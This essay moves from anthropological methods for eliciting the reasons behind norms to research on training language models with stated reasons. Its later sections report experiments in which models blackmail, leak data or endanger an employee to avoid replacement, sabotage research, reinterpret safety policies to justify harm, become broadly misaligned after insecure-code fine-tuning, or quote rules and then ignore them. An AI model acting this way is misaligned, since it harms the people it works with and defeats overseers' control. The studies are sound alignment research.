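Anthropologists have long asked questions like what Ben means by "helpful". A few answers can replace years of watching, but people may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with what they did.

### How fieldworkers ask

The questions Harris considers essential include "Is this the same as that?", "What ought you to do in these circumstances?" and "Why do you do this?" At the temple that forbids photography, a fieldworker might ask a member whether sketching the hall is the same sort of act as photographing it, whether a visitor may use a camera when nobody is praying, and what the ban is for.

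By asking members questions about sameness and appropriateness, a fieldworker can learn about cases without waiting for them to occur. The observer at the temple had seen only two of the eight types of case, and years might pass before anyone used a flash in an empty hall. A member can judge all eight in an afternoon. The fieldworker can also change one feature at a time, as a linguist does by changing "rip" to "lip", whereas the visits an observer happens to see may differ in several features at once.

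The answers are still only verdicts, though, and the cases are imagined. To be ready for something nobody has thought of yet, such as the laser scanner, the fieldworker has to ask people why they reach those verdicts.

But "why" questions are the easiest to answer badly. Harris, following Pike, compares the purpose of an act to the "-ly" in "lovingly". English speakers use the ending correctly but may be unable to say what it means, so a linguist infers its meaning from where it occurs. A fieldworker may have to infer an act's purpose in the same way, from where people perform it and where they say it would be out of place. People can recite other rules, and Harris gives examples such as the rules of poker and the way to make a shrunken head. Pike also allowed for recited rules, such as "don't use double negatives", though someone who recites that rule may well break it in the next sentence.

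A question can be foreign to the person answering it. The anthropologist Charles Frake therefore wanted fieldworkers to find questions that made sense in the culture they were studying, and then collect the contrasting answers appropriate to each.

### Many analyses of the same words

In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of American anthropologists hoped to recover the categories in people's heads by questioning them systematically. They often studied kinship terms, using a method called componential analysis. The analyst looks for distinctions of meaning, such as sex and generation, that together separate every term in a set from every other. Boster, in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, admires the "heart-squeezing beauty" of Harold Conklin's 1962 analysis of the eight pronouns of Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines. Conklin distinguishes the pronouns by whether they include the speaker,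 whether they include the hearer, and whether the group they refer to is minimal. These three yes-or-no distinctions give eight combinations, one for each pronoun.

In *Cognition and Componential Analysis* (1964), Robbins Burling challenged this work by asking how many alternative analyses of a set of terms are logically possible, and what their number implied for the claim that one of them describes how people think. As far as Burling knew, nobody had considered either question.

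The number of possible analyses grows quickly with the number of terms. Sorting "father", "mother", "son" and "daughter" by sex and by generation gives each term its own box in a two-by-two table. Pairing father with daughter and mother with son also halves the list, and any two of these three divisions will separate all four terms. An analyst could instead divide the list in two and keep dividing each part, using different distinctions in different parts, until every term stood alone. There are 15 ways to do that. With eight terms, there are 840 ways to arrange them on a cube like Conklin's and 135,135 ways to divide them step by step. Many of these would rest on distinctions that nobody could name, but all of them would fit data that recorded only which term people use for which relative.

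Burling still saw limited but real value in such analyses. By 1969 he held that rules of this kind "stand or fall on their ability to account for observable phenomena", and that whether they were psychologically real was an entirely separate question.

Harris agreed about one sort of rule. If an anthropologist only wants to summarize who lives with whom, it doesn't matter whether the residents have the same rule in mind. But Harris argued that a rule meant to explain what people find grammatical or proper must exist in their heads, not only in the anthropologist's.

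His test was to predict informants' further judgments. Suppose an anthropologist knows that a group forbids sex between close relatives, and concludes that a man may not marry his mother's brother's daughter. If informants reject that conclusion, the rule the anthropologist recorded isn't the one they use. Harris wrote that if two rival rules predict informants' judgments equally well, we have to grant them equal psychological reality.

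Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade (1964) had already run a test of this sort on two analyses of American kinship terms. Anthony Wallace and John Atkins (1960) had arranged the terms by absolute generation, which puts "grandfather" next to "father" and far from "grandson." Romney and D'Andrade instead paired "grandfather" with "grandson," because each is two generations from the speaker and each is the other's reciprocal. They gave 116 high school students all 56 possible trios from a list of eight male kin terms and asked which term in each trio differed most from the other two. For the trio of grandfather, father and grandson, their analysis implied that students would pick "father," while Wallace and Atkins's implied that they would pick "grandson." The students' judgments fit Romney and D'Andrade's analysis better.

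Boster thinks this result is fragile. If the trio is "my grandfather, my father and my grandson", most people will pick the grandson. The word "my" makes them think of particular people instead of relationships, and two mature men resemble each other more than either resembles a boy. So both analyses may describe something that speakers do, and the wording of the question determines which one the researcher finds.

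### What the reply concedes

Harris concedes in reply that asking people doesn't eliminate underdetermination. It moves the problem from what people do to what they say about further cases, and accounts that agree on every answer are tied, much like two reward functions that fit the same behavior. Some anthropologists had wanted more than agreement with people's answers. Colby, Fernandez and Kronenfeld (1981) recall in *toward a convergence of cognitive and symbolic anthropology* that the early researchers considered the "correct" analysis to be the one closest to the participants' own. But if two analyses predict every answer equally well, nothing informants could add would show which is closer.

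But this is less of a problem for norms than for kinship terms. Hardly any English speaker could say whether they store "grandson" by absolute or relative generation, whereas parents in the Brazilian town could say that siblings were sharing a pair of shoes. An account of a norm that includes its rationale also predicts how people will answer "What is this for?" and whether they will accept a reason someone else proposes. So even when two rationales lead to the same verdict in every case, people's answers can still distinguish them.

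There may also be fewer serious candidates than the arithmetic suggests. Boster describes a 1967 study in which Sara Nerlove and Kimball Romney calculated that eight kinds of sibling, such as a woman's elder brother, can be assigned to words in 4,140 ways. In a sample of 245 societies, only 12 of these occurred regularly. If people favor so few of the possible systems, an analyst has some grounds for dismissing a bizarre one. *Kinship semantics* (Wierzbicka 1987) goes further, arguing that we can find the real meaning of kinship terms by analyzing them with concepts that every language has a word for. This should keep an anthropologist's English from influencing the result, though two analyses in universal concepts might still both fit the same terms.

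The concession does matter when nobody runs the test. Harris complained about scholars in New Haven who analyzed published lists of terms from the Trobriand Islands. The scholars couldn't ask follow-up questions because the informants were anonymous or dead. According to Boster, researchers soon stopped building a model with one set of data and testing it with another, because they began to build their models directly from people's similarity judgments.

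### The calves of Kerala

Farmers in Trivandrum district in Kerala, southern India, affirmed the Hindu prohibition on slaughtering cattle and insisted that they would never kill one of their animals, starve it or deliberately shorten its life. Yet Harris reports in *Emic, etic y ratio de sexos en el ganado vacuno*, a passage from the Spanish edition of a textbook, that male calves there died at almost twice the rate of females. Among calves in their first year, there were 67 males for every 100 females.

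The farmers knew that more male calves died than female calves. They explained that males were weaker and got sick more often. When asked why, some suggested that the males ate less. Eventually several admitted that this was because they let the males have only a few seconds at their mother's udder. Mostowlansky and Rota add that farmers had claimed to feed all calves equally.

In the farmers' own (emic) account, every calf had a right to life. None of them offered the etic account that Harris preferred, which was that they were culling unwanted males, letting some starve quickly and others slowly, to adjust the sex ratio of their herds to the local ecology and economy. Kerala had little demand for draft animals, so a male calf was of little use to its owner, while a female would grow up to be a cow.

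The best evidence for this comes from outside Kerala. In parts of India with different ecological and economic conditions, female cattle died more often than males, and some states had more than 200 adult oxen for every 100 cows. If males were simply frail, they should die more often everywhere.

The figures from Kerala need more care. If equal numbers of males and females are born, males die at twice the female rate, and calves leave the herd only by dying, then about half the males and a quarter of the females would have to die before the count to leave 67 males for every 100 females. Those are high death rates, and farmers may also have sold or given away some males, which would lower the ratio without any starvation. *Bovine Sex and Species Ratios in India* (Vaidyanathan, Nair and Harris, 1982) later took the subject beyond one district, and *Current Anthropology* published it with comments.

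A more basic objection is that a useful effect doesn't by itself explain a practice. *Cultural Materialism*, a chapter of the book *The Taming of Evolution*, groups Harris with sociobiologists such as E. O. Wilson, whose supposedly evolutionary theories, it argues, rely on older, non-evolutionary ideas. For the effect to be a function, something has to connect the district's need for oxen with how many seconds a calf spends at the udder. Perhaps farmers who fed useless males grew poorer, and their neighbors copied someone else. Or perhaps each farmer worked out the economics privately and kept quiet to avoid admitting a grave offense. In that case the economics would be an unspoken reason as well as a function. A Spanish school worksheet that reprints the passage asks pupils whether the farmers are hypocrites, and Harris's evidence doesn't settle that question.

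The example does show why an observer needs both Harris's explanation and the farmers' own. If the price of oxen doubles, Harris's explanation predicts that more male calves will survive, while the farmers' talk of weak males gives no reason to expect a change. But if somebody asks whether a farmer may sell a sickly male calf to a butcher, the farmers would probably be appalled, even though the sale makes economic sense. What they said about the right to life would help an observer predict that reaction.

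Strictly speaking, the right to life is the rationale for the norm against killing cattle, while the economic function belongs to a separate practice, pulling male calves off the udder, which the farmers didn't describe as a norm.

### A useful rule without an agreed reason

On Yasawa Island in Fiji, the rationale for one norm differs from its function. Joseph and Natalie Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied taboos that keep pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating certain marine animals, including sharks, moray eels and barracuda. Many of the forbidden species can carry ciguatera toxin, which causes fish poisoning. The Henrichs estimated that the taboos cut a woman's chance of this poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% while breastfeeding.

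The women didn't agree on a reason. Some said eating shark would give the baby rough skin. The women had learned the taboos from their mothers, grandmothers and other older women, and from women with a local reputation for wisdom. If each generation copies advisers whose families do well, good advice can spread without anyone knowing why it works. Useless advice can spread the same way. The Henrichs found some taboos that protected nobody, and they attributed these partly to people generalizing from one forbidden food to others.

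The match between the forbidden species and the toxic ones, and the way women learn the taboos, make it a good guess that the taboos survived because they reduce the risk of poisoning, though the reduced risk doesn't prove this by itself.

If a shop on the island started selling canned shark from waters free of the toxin, the risk of poisoning would be no reason to avoid it, but a worry about rough skin still would be. A woman whose only reason is that her grandmother told her to avoid shark would have to ask her grandmother. An observer who had discovered the toxin would know more about the taboo than anyone on Yasawa, but could still be wrong about who would eat the canned shark.

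### Reasons that people make up afterward

The answer about rough skin may be an old belief, or a woman may have come up with it because a visitor wanted a reason. Psychologists have shown that people can come up with reasons this way without noticing.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 passersby in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but no one gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

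Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question whether these shoppers were wrong about their reasons. People may examine the stockings from left to right and prefer each pair to the one before unless it seems worse. Position would then affect only the order in which they looked, and a shopper who said "this pair felt better" could be reporting the judgment that led to the choice.

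Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people often don't observe what caused their behavior, and instead consult a theory of what usually causes such behavior. They found that people who had only heard about a situation tended to offer the same explanations as those who had been in it. This makes people's explanations poor evidence of causes but somewhat better evidence of rationales, since a theory that everybody in a group shares about why one does something comes close to being a rationale.

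People can also keep a moral judgment after giving up their reasons for it. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many students said this was wrong, citing birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, some dropped their reasons but still said it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

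Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that students may have run out of reasons only because the interviewer rejected the ones they gave. Many of their own participants didn't believe the story's claim that the encounter would do no harm. Others thought that breaking a moral norm was itself a reason to call an act wrong. Once the researchers allowed for both, hardly anyone was dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, then checked whether people who appealed to harm could state the principle and apply it to other cases. Many failed to do so consistently, which suggests that they weren't using harm as their standard.

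Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a researcher has altered their choice, is harder to explain away. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. On the other swapped trials, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had.

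In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall and colleagues (2012) adapted the trick for moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with a page of moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two. When participants read their answers back and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

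### Two ways for a stated reason to be wrong

The reason someone gives for following a norm may not have caused them to follow it, and they might not use it to judge a new case. Experiments on made-up reasons mostly test whether the stated reason caused the behavior, but a learner who wants to apply the norm needs to know whether the person would use that reason to judge new cases.

A temple guard might stop a photographer because the guard's feet hurt and the photographer is smirking, but say he did it "because of the flash". The flash isn't why he acted, but it is still the standard he applies if he and the other guards regularly stop visitors who use flash, leave the rest alone, and would back down if the camera turned out to have no flash. Conversely, a flash in the eyes might be what made a guard shout, although he would never say that the temple forbids photography to protect his eyesight.

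An invented reason can even come to shape a person's later opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people gave to political questions. Participants corrected only half of the reversals. A week later, their opinions had shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for them. Their arguments couldn't have caused their original answers, which were the opposite, but they helped to shape the later ones.

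So a fieldworker can check a rationale without settling what caused anyone's behavior. After a member says "light fades the paintings", the fieldworker can ask about a photograph without flash, a bright lantern, and a conservator who needs one flash to document damage. If the member's answers depend on how much light would reach the paintings, the reason has some influence on the member's judgments. If the member forbids the photograph but allows the lantern, it probably doesn't, however sincerely the member gave it. This applies Harris's test of further judgments to a reason. The test needs several members, and ideally several occasions, because one person may be trying to sound consistent.

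### Reasons in print

Language models learn from books, court opinions, advice columns and internet arguments that contain stated reasons as well as descriptions of conduct. This gives them an advantage over a learner that only watches, which depends on a designer to think of the possible rationales. A language model can readily suggest several for the temple's ban, and somebody at the temple could then say which, if any, is right.

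The model's suggestion becomes a problem if it replaces that conversation. By Harris's standard, any competent reader can record the surface meaning of a written reason. That doesn't settle what the writer meant by it or whether other members of the group would endorse it, and the writer is usually not there to ask. Someone reading a collection of text is in the same position as the scholars in New Haven. We can ask the model a follow-up question, but its answer is a prediction of what people might say, and it becomes evidence about them only if someone checks it.

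Boster likens Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence to the anthropologist Ward Goodenough's standard for an ethnography, which is that a reader could use it to pass as a native. Under Harris's rule, a language model that predicted informants' verdicts and explanations as well as the best ethnography would deserve the same standing. But checking its predictions would still require verdicts and explanations from people, and the check is most needed for the groups with the least writing about them.

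Which reasons reach print also depends on who does the writing. Harris recommended comparing the rules that fieldworkers elicit from officials and workers, men and women, and landowners and peasants. Officials and landowners have generally left more written records. The Yasawan women passed on their taboos by talking, and their reasons reached print because two researchers asked for them. The same is true of the farmers of Kerala, whose remarks survive in a passage by Harris, a critic of their explanation. A model that learned about the Kerala calves from Harris would learn the farmers' rationale alongside the function he proposed, from a text that favors his account.

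People also write for an audience. Suppose the women in Bicchieri's example, who wear a veil they privately dislike, each published a respectful essay about faith. The essays would agree with one another, but nearly all of them would misrepresent what the writer thinks. Collecting more essays wouldn't correct this, though talking to the women privately might.

### Surveys on the researcher's axes

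Researchers often check which culture's values a language model expresses by giving it a survey designed for people. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, gave several GPT models ten questions from international values surveys, on topics such as trust, national pride, the importance of God and signing petitions. They compared the answers with survey results from 107 countries and territories by plotting both on a well-known map of the world's cultures, whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. By default, the models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's results in 71% to 81% of cases.

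This helps detect a bias but reveals little about reasons. A person may never have signed a petition because they trust the government, because they fear it, or because nobody has ever asked them to sign one. All three reasons lead to the same answer and the same shift along the same axis. A model could therefore match a country's position exactly while attributing to its people reasons that none of them hold.

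By Harris's definition, the surveys themselves are partly emic and partly etic. He counted opinion polls among the possible materials of emic research, because they ask participants what they think. But he also held that informants who answer in the observer's categories are giving an etic description. In these surveys, researchers choose the questions and derive the axes, so respondents contribute only their answers and may never have thought of "self-expression" as one end of an axis. When a language model fills in the survey, it lacks even the participants' own answers, which were its only emic part.

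The scores can also be unstable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that changing a question's format could alter a model's apparent cultural values. They also found that a model's match with a culture on some dimensions did not reliably predict its match on others.

Anthropologists have argued about this before. After the Second World War, graduate students at Yale coded hundreds of societies for George Peter Murdock's cross-cultural comparisons, recording what their walls were made of and how their members married. According to Boster, the students often felt they had to assign codes that poorly reflected how people understood themselves. Their rebellion led to the elicitation methods that Burling later questioned.

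Something similar may be starting in research on language models, where *Culture in the Code* and the auditing framework *Not What, But How* (both 2026) borrow from anthropology. But an audit is emic only if participants have a say in what it measures, so citing Pike and Harris isn't enough. A researcher could show the temple's members a model's explanation of their ban, ask them to correct it in their own words, and test whether the corrected version predicts what they say about the next visitor's camera.

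## Do models generalize better when they are taught the reasons?

Once a fieldworker knows why a group holds a norm, a developer can include that reason in a language model's training text. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested whether such reasons change what models do in situations their training didn't cover. Most teams wrote the rules or preferences themselves, so they could keep the examples of conduct the same and change only the reason.

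### One set of cheeses, two explanations

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from example conversations how an assistant should respond. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between the two, called midtraining. In this stage, the model learns from documents that discuss a Model Spec, a developer's description of how a model should act, and explain why it should act that way. The team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or in its fellowship program.

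In their simplest experiment, the researchers wrote two specs for a model with the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One explained these tastes by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese, which fitted either explanation.

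The first copy then preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had learned from the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these tendencies more weakly.

The result has two possible explanations. The model may have treated its taste in cheese as an instance of a broader value and applied that value elsewhere. Or the documents may have contained enough praise of America to make any model more pro-American, whatever it had learned about cheese. If the first explanation is right, documents and conversations together should have a bigger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

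Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and calculated this extra effect:

T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T measures how strongly a model shows the value. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with the conversations, 60% with the documents and 80% with both. The separate effects would add up to 65%, so the extra effect is 15 percentage points.

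Baines and colleagues tested two explanations on six models, which gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed an extra effect of 0.16 for the American explanation and none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo showed 0.20 for affordability and none for America. Only Granite clearly showed both effects, though Gemma came close. Some of the zeros may be noise, because they trained each version only once, whereas Li and colleagues trained theirs four times. But this replication only weakly supports the claim that the same conversations can lead a model in either direction, since that claim requires both effects in the same model.

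### Agents about to lose their jobs

Li and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model reasons could prevent serious misconduct. In their test, a model managing a company's email discovers that the company may replace it. The model could prevent its replacement by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

The researchers wrote a spec that explained how fear of termination can undermine good judgment, and why a model that knows little about its situation should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models on documents about this spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed it, in which the model only answered a user and had no email account to manage.

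The table shows how often two Alibaba models took the harmful action. The figures in parentheses are from Baines and colleagues, who retested the models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Spec documents, then demonstrations | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, demonstrations with reasoning achieved most of the improvement on their own, and adding the documents lowered the rate by only about three more points in the second set of measurements.

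The documents also added 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, much of it about self-preservation, the subject of the test. Part of their advantage may come from this extra training on the topic rather than from the reasons. But neither the documents nor the demonstrations were enough on their own.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to do equally well. Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many as when it learned only from demonstrations with reasoning. With 80,000 demonstrations, though, training Qwen3 only on demonstrations with reasoning worked about as well as adding the documents, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. Since the written reasoning contains the reasons, this suggests that a model can learn them from enough worked examples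 as well as from documents, not that it can do without them.

One of the researchers said in the comments on *Model Spec Midtraining* that the two experiments introduced the documents at different stages. In the email test, they gave the documents to models that had already been trained as assistants, because they wanted to know whether the method would work on finished models. In the cheese experiment, the documents came before assistant training, which is the method's usual order. Success in one experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about the procedure in the other.

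### Explaining rules or adding more of them

A comparison of three specs comes closer to isolating the effect of the reasons. All three contained the same five rules. The first stated only what each rule required, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training text for all three.

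Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions in the email test, but the models' reasoning differed. Models that had learned only the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify the harmful action, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
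| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The explanations seem to have closed more loopholes than they opened, at least on Qwen2.5. They could easily have done the opposite, because someone who knows the purpose of a rule can argue that it doesn't apply in a particular case, which is harder for someone who knows only the wording. On Qwen3, the gap between explanations and subrules is too small to mean much.

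Even this comparison doesn't show which part of an explanation helped. The explanations covered both why the rules existed and why the model should follow them. A model might misuse a policy less because it understands what the policy protects, or because it has learned from millions of words that the policy matters. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could write an equally long spec that urges the model to follow the rules without explaining their purpose.

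### Good conduct with and without ethical reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes which related methods worked on Anthropic's own models. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before any further training, it did so 22% of the time on average.

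They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced almost the same temptation as in the test and didn't give in. The rate fell only to 15%.

The researchers then produced new transcripts by giving an assistant extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to oppose deception and to object openly to unfair rules without breaking them. They deleted these instructions before training. As before, they kept only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted, but now it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. In one, it could have improved its own evaluation by altering performance data. It noted that this would falsify records, called the evaluation inadequate, and decided to object through proper channels. Training on the best set of these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%.

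The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, so the better result must come from something else in the responses. Kutasov and colleagues think it was the reasoning. But the extra instructions also told the assistant to follow established norms and defer to people, and these attitudes may have shown in its responses whether or not it gave reasons for them. Differences in the number of transcripts are a less likely explanation, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set.

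In their next dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives advice but never faces a temptation of its own. Three million tokens of this advice improved Claude's conduct as much as 85 million tokens of the temptation transcripts. The model trained on the advice also scored better on a broader check for misconduct. These results are harder to explain as imitation, because Claude had only seen an assistant giving advice and had no refusal to copy.

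Claude produced the advice by writing a first answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting step, the rate of misconduct after training was 19%, compared with about 1% with it. Leaving out another step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised the rate only to 2%.

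The rewriting evidently matters a great deal, but it could have changed several things at once. A rewritten answer may give better reasons, recommend something different, consider more people's interests, or just be clearer. Kutasov and colleagues describe the rewriting as a way to raise the quality of responses, and report that doing so helped repeatedly. A stricter test would keep the rewritten advice and either remove its reasons or replace them with equally polished ones unrelated to the case.

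The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments. The stories describe a character's motives as well as its actions, but the researchers say any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that training on stories generalizes far. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well and explained why they had avoided the alternative, and a second copy on documents about AI systems that behaved badly. The two copies differed on questions close to the documents, but most of the difference disappeared after training on math and coding problems. In tests where the models had to carry out tasks,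 both were indistinguishable from a model that had seen neither set of documents.

By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training. But their later training rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI's documents also differed in that they contained invented scenarios and no spec. The two results are compatible if a model retains a reason only when later training gives it chances to use that reason, but neither team tested this.

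### The same code for a different purpose

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues ran an experiment in which the assistant's acts stayed the same and only the user's request changed. They fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asked for computer code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without warning the user. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions was about 20%, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o, according to *人工知能*, Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the version that *Nature* published in January 2026.

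In a second dataset, the assistant supplied the same code, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. Models trained on these conversations did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the user's request gave the assistant a non-malicious reason to write the code. The assistants in the two datasets, like Pike's two speakers in parliament, used the same words to do different things.

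A stated purpose doesn't always remove the effect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and confirmed that the version trained on the educational requests gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they placed the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In one, the model answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. A version trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone didn't cause the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on the educational requests gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, so the problem may depend on the model.

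In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of accounting for bad behavior into a training method. They began each training example with an instruction that called for the unwanted behavior, then removed the instruction when testing the model. In one experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English but still often used capitals.

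The same method worked on the insecure code. When every training example included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not, so the content of the instruction matters.

The educational requests supplied an innocent purpose and the words "malicious, evil" supplied a guilty one, yet both stopped the misbehavior from spreading. Tan and colleagues propose that either kind of statement makes the behavior less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model in general. They regard the educational requests as a form of inoculation. On this view, a stated purpose could keep misbehavior from spreading even if the model doesn't treat that purpose as a good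 reason for anything.

Later experiments also suggest that models can respond to the form of such instructions more than to their meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested, most of the resulting models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time with the instruction and almost never without it. They also often did so when the researchers told them never to adopt unexpected characters, which a person who understood the original instruction would have taken as a reason to stop.

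The pattern held in more recent studies. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks unwanted behavior with an invented word. Related terms such as "quarantine" raised the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to as much as 51%, even though the test prompts didn't contain the invented word. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behavior also produced internal states closer to those produced by the original instruction.

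Training methods can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When it was trained on answers it had written itself, it later gave misaligned answers to 12% of prompts that included the original instruction, compared with 22% when the training answers came from another model.

### Reasons that developers supply

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the reason. Nobody could have discovered from Li and colleagues' cheese conversations whether anyone cared about affordability, because the conversations fitted both explanations. The researchers supplied the missing information in the documents.

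A wrong reason could therefore spread as readily as a right one. If a developer gave the wrong reason for the temple's ban on photography, a model could learn that reason, and examples that fit both it and the real one wouldn't correct the mistake.

Baines and colleagues ran an experiment in which two opposed aims generalized about equally well. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who followed a charter that gave priority to the sufficiently skilled crew with the fewest voyages that year. Another set described clerks who maximized profit by hiring the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 examples in which the crew that had priority under the charter was also the cheapest.

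When the two aims later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This is a stronger version of the cheese result. The documents about profit worked as well as those about fairness between crews.

However, a small share of contrary examples weakened the learned aim. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the clerk acted against the aim in the documents, the first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time.

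It was reasonable for these 164 examples to outweigh 190 million tokens of documents, because they were the only examples that showed which aim the clerk was following. The other 98% fitted both aims. But real training data contain mistakes, and a model can't identify which of the rare examples that distinguish between aims are wrong.

The benefit of teaching reasons was somewhat more robust in the email test. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the demonstrations for Qwen2.5 with responses that contradicted the spec, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on the documents, compared with 65% in the model trained without them. With 20% contradictory responses, even the model trained on the documents behaved as badly as the original model.

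The charter experiment also tested whether models would follow rules they had only read about. The documents covered seven rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had never seen the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

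These figures are weaker evidence against teaching reasons than they seem. According to the instructions for writing the documents, the clerk's basic aim was to apply the charter exactly. That is a reason to obey the rules, but it doesn't explain why a crew with fewer voyages should go first. Documents that explained each rule's purpose might have helped more. When Li and colleagues compared such explanations with bare rules, the explanations helped more.

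### Giving a reason and acting on it

A model can also learn to recite a reason without acting on it. After the 164 contrary examples, the copy of GLM-4.5-Air that had learned about the charter usually ignored it when assigning crews. Yet in conversation, its answers about the rules were roughly as accurate as before, and they still expressed a preference for following the rules over profit.

Something similar happened when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct choices, instead of fine-tuning on examples. In its written reasoning, a Gemma 4 model used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. It isn't clear whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

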